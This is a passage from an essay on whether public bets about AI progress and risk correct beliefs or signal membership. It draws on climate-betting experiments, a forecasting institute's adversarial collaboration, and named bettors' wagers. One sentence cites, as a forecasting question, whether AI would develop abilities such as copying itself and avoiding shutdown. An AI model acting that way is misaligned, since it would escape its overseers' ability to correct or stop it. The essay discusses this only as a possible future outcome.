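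They fixed this in a second study of 664 people with less extreme views. For 35 days, 356 of them received a daily question about the climate, on which they could bet up to $1. The other 308 bet on sports and entertainment. The climate bettors ended up 0.08 standard deviations more concerned than the other group and 0.09 more supportive of action. They also answered 1.58 more questions correctly on a 20-question test of climate knowledge, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. These differences would move a person from the median to about the 53rd percentile for concern and about the 70th for knowledge.

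This time, the effects on concern and support didn't depend on how much people won, though more successful bettors learned more. Conservatives' support for action rose more than other people's, which suggests that markets might reach people who don't already agree.

But it's hard to say how much of this came from betting. Each climate question appeared with a chart of past data, and the study had no comparison group that saw the charts for a month without betting. The analysis also left out people who placed fewer than 15 bets or spent less than $10, so it describes those who stayed interested.

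Concern is also a poor measure of whether people's beliefs have improved, because becoming more worried is a correction only if someone was not worried enough before. Cerf and colleagues could point to a scientific consensus on climate change, but there is none on AI timelines. The knowledge test is a better measure, and it suggests that people could learn a good deal from a market on AI benchmarks. Barnett bet on the MATH benchmark before he had looked through its problems, and he changed his estimate when he did.

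### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Betting on milestones can settle a disagreement about AI only if the milestones would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by having 22 people who disagreed about AI risk study their disagreement together (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Eleven, nine of them superforecasters, were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven were concerned experts whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement.

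The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert 31. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their numbers for reasons other than the arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

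Their main task was to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do the most to change their views about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 5%. If each new answer closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving the original gap would take about 14 answers.

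Many popular subjects for bets, such as AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities, weren't strong tests for either group. The two groups often found different questions persuasive. The concerned experts mostly wanted to know how AI safety research would go, while the skeptics wanted to see whether AI would seek power or help create lethal technology.

Both groups did find one kind of question highly informative: whether their peers would change their minds. This fits the signaling hypothesis, because people who value membership want to believe what their friends believe. It is also reasonable, since a colleague who knows the subject and changes her mind has probably learned something. The danger, as described earlier, is that five friends all take their date from the same researcher.

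One reader of the results thought they reflected badly on the concerned group. He reasoned that if an argument can't move smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to support such an unusual conclusion. He also thought the concerned experts had more reason to be biased, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. Superforecasters have little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

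The point about bias is fair. But superforecasters had also given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, so their refusal to be persuaded is weaker evidence about AI than it would be about an election. They worked long hours, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. They seem to have started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and the other side could not have shown them anything in eight weeks that would refute that.

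The study has clear limits as evidence about AI timelines. It was small, nobody had to bet, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly. The participants were also arguing about AI's danger. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned experts 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

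Scientists who collaborate with their opponents do somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), a survey of researchers who had tried it, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. These researchers can usually run an experiment together and see the result, whereas participants in the AI project had to imagine how they would react to events in 2030.

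### What bettors say they want

People who bet on AI are often open about wanting attention. Someone, evidently Nathan Helm-Burger, took the 2030 side of Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 offer for $1,500 against $500. He wrote in the discussion of the offer that his goal was to "convince people that I take my beliefs seriously." When someone suggested that he ask for payment up front, in case AI made money worthless, he replied that he wasn't worried about the details because the sum wouldn't much affect how he lived.

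With $2,000 at stake in total, publicity worth $200 to him would have made the bet attractive at a credence of just over 65% instead of 75%. He may well have been more confident than that. He wanted to show sincerity rather than group membership. He also specified that he was betting only on "frightening progress" toward runaway AI by the deadline, not on runaway AI itself. Advocates of betting would expect a stake to make people more specific in this way.

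Greg Colbourn's bet with Vasco Grilo is just as hard to classify. If betting corrects beliefs, bettors should look for opponents outside their group, and Colbourn did. But in the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, he explained that the "signalling value" would be higher against someone outside effective altruism. He had also accepted a shorter deadline than he wanted so that the bet could be the first of its kind. The choice of an outside opponent therefore doesn't always show whether a bettor wants publicity or a fair test. Colbourn's offer to take up to $250,000 is a lot to risk for publicity, so it is the best evidence that he wanted more than attention.

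Another of Grilo's bets shows how a desire to be on the record can affect the odds. In May 2025 he bet the superforecaster David Manheim $2,000 against $1,000 that US unemployment in 2027 would be below 8%, with the loser donating the money (Grilo 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*). Manheim needed a one-in-three chance of winning to break even on average. He said he considered the odds close to fair and was betting mostly to put his pessimistic views about the economy on record. He also called the bet a useful hedge, since he would need the money more if he was right.

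A commenter objected that people who consider betting a virtue can be so eager to bet that they accept odds at which they expect to gain almost nothing. Onlookers then learn less, because they usually assume that both sides expect to profit. An onlooker who assumed this of Manheim would have put his credence well above one in three. Another commenter thought Grilo would have accepted worse odds, and Manheim replied that he would have been happy to get better ones. Two people bargaining hard for money would probably have settled on more informative odds.

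In the same discussion, Grilo proposed a larger bet in which Thomas Kwa would stake $4,000 on short timelines to win $12,000, which breaks even at a 25% chance of winning. Kwa thought he would make money on average, but he turned the bet down. He said that financial markets would probably offer better odds on such an unlikely outcome, and that "a few hundred dollars is enough to generate good EA [effective altruism] forum discussion".

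Kwa separates two purposes of betting that people often combine. Someone who wants to profit from an unusual belief should look for the best price, which another forum user is unlikely to offer. Someone who wants a good argument needs only enough money at stake to make both sides define their terms. On this view, small stakes are sensible and are weak evidence about sincerity. With small stakes, most of the benefit comes from the discussion, as Tabarrok suggested in reply to Cowen, and the money does little to punish exaggeration.

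The stakes in most public AI wagers fit Kwa's description. Alexander bet $100 on image generators, and Marcus and Brundage pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins. A few bets, such as the $300,000 wager on economic growth, are much too large to be tokens for most people. But people who make such bets may be unusually rich as well as unusually confident, so the size of the stakes is only a rough guide to how sure they are.

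Some bets can't correct a group's beliefs because everyone in the group shares the belief that matters. In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian that he and other technology executives had a betting pool in a group chat on the first year in which one person would run a billion-dollar company alone. Altman said this would have been unimaginable without AI.

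The pool may identify which executives are good at predicting dates, and it probably encourages them to think about the question. But participants bet on when such a company will appear, so the pool doesn't easily accommodate someone who thinks it won't happen for decades. If no such company appears in a given year, the executive who chose that year loses to a friend who chose a later one, and none of them has to question their shared assumption that it will happen soon. A bet from one skeptic would test that assumption more than bets from ten more executives.

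### Credit for making the offer

Skeptics can also bet for show. One critic in the 2022 discussion complained that people with long timelines get to display their intellectual virtue "from a calm, unbothered position", while those raising the alarm sound desperate. Barnett denied that he was just trying to look calm and superior, but said he understood how the post gave that impression.

The complaint has some merit because readers can mistake an offer to bet for an argument. Barnett and Besiroglu gave no reasons for expecting slow progress. Barnett defended this by saying that people would make fewer bets if they had to spend hours writing an analysis for each one, which is probably true. But another critic worried that many readers still treated the offer as evidence and were voting for it to cheer for their side.

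A LessWrong moderator put the offer on the site's front page because he was "very excited about bets" on AI timelines, while the post it answered stayed on its author's personal blog. He explained, reasonably, that the front page is for factual questions and the earlier post was partly a call for leaders to act. He also persuaded Barnett to replace a title about effective altruism's leadership with a neutral one. Still, the skeptics gained readers and votes because their post offered a bet, before anyone could know whether they were right.

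They also kept some of that credit when they were losing. Later in 2022, Barnett worried that losing would destroy his credibility. A reader reassured him that it wouldn't hurt his credibility much, because he had "made a bet, which is virtuous". The signaling hypothesis predicts this, since the praise didn't depend on the result.

It may still be a good policy. If losing a bet ruined people's reputations, only the very confident would offer one, and everyone else would stick to vague predictions that nobody can check. The drawback is that people can earn respect with careless bets, and Barnett himself thought this one was careless. A community could reduce this problem by praising people for offering bets but judging their expertise by how their bets turn out.

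The offer also seems to have changed what one believer was willing to say. The believer who wrote the original post retracted it within days, mainly because it hadn't been constructive, and praised the bet as a better way to disagree. No milestone had resolved by then, so the change came from the skeptics' example. The skeptics later lost the bet, so a reader who took the retraction as a sign that progress would be slow drew the wrong conclusion.

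Few believers accepted the offer, which also gave skeptics a reason to doubt them. One reader pointed out that dozens or even hundreds of forum members with short timelines must have seen it, and wondered whether they believed what they said. Someone who put the chance of winning at 70% could expect to gain $200 by staking $500 at even odds. Barnett's own explanation was that few people had looked closely enough at the benchmarks to realize how easy they were. Checking seven sets of terms takes hours, and a well-paid programmer may not find $200 worth the time. But one might expect people who had told others to prepare for dangerous AI within a few years to spend those hours anyway.

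### Changing one's mind after losing

The strongest evidence for the discipline hypothesis is how bettors respond to losing. After GPT-4 passed his exams, Caplan admitted that he expected to lose. Barnett moved his dates earlier, and Litt conceded years before his deadline. None of them looked for an excuse in the terms of the bet. Bettors can also learn from winning. One bettor in the 2022 discussion linked to an earlier wager that he had won sooner than he expected, and took it as evidence that the speed of AI progress had surprised him.

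However, these people chose to bet in public and then to write about losing, and those who lost and said nothing are much harder to find. It's also hard to separate the effect of the bet from the effect of the news. Todd revised his forecasting methods after his survey answers proved too low, and LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's effect on society, apparently without having lost a bet. A written forecast with a number and a date may have most of the corrective effect of a bet.

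Losing can also make people more careful about betting without settling what they disagree about. When Barnett first realized he would probably lose, a reader offered him another bet at the same odds, with a harder benchmark in place of MATH. Barnett declined, saying that his mistake had been carelessness and that he didn't want to spend the time to find a good replacement. That was sensible, but it left his remaining doubts about short timelines without a similar test.

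Even strong supporters of forecasting can reject a result they dislike. Scott Alexander did so after the two AI forecasters gave a US–China treaty on AI only a 1–2% chance. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had an "uh oh" moment, because his movement had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably unlike the ones AI forecasters are good at, and noted that AI experts had beaten superforecasters at predicting AI.

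His second reason is weaker than it looks, because the experts' advantage was in forecasting AI's abilities, and a treaty between two governments is much closer to the political questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation. His first reason is better, because nobody has tested AI forecasters much on long-term events without close precedents.

Alexander also didn't need to reject the forecasts to keep supporting the treaty. A 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify a great deal of work, and campaigners may be able to raise that chance. Loyalty to the movement therefore plausibly explains part of his reaction, and he more or less conceded this when he called the reaction "a bad look". He deserves credit for disclosing it in an essay that urges readers to trust such forecasts.

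A bet would have made him say how far he disagreed. At Preseen's figure of 2.2%, a contract that pays $100 if the treaty happens should cost $2.20. A supporter who puts the chance at 10% would expect to gain an average of $7.80 per contract. A supporter who wouldn't buy any at that price may not disagree with the AI forecasters as much as he thinks.
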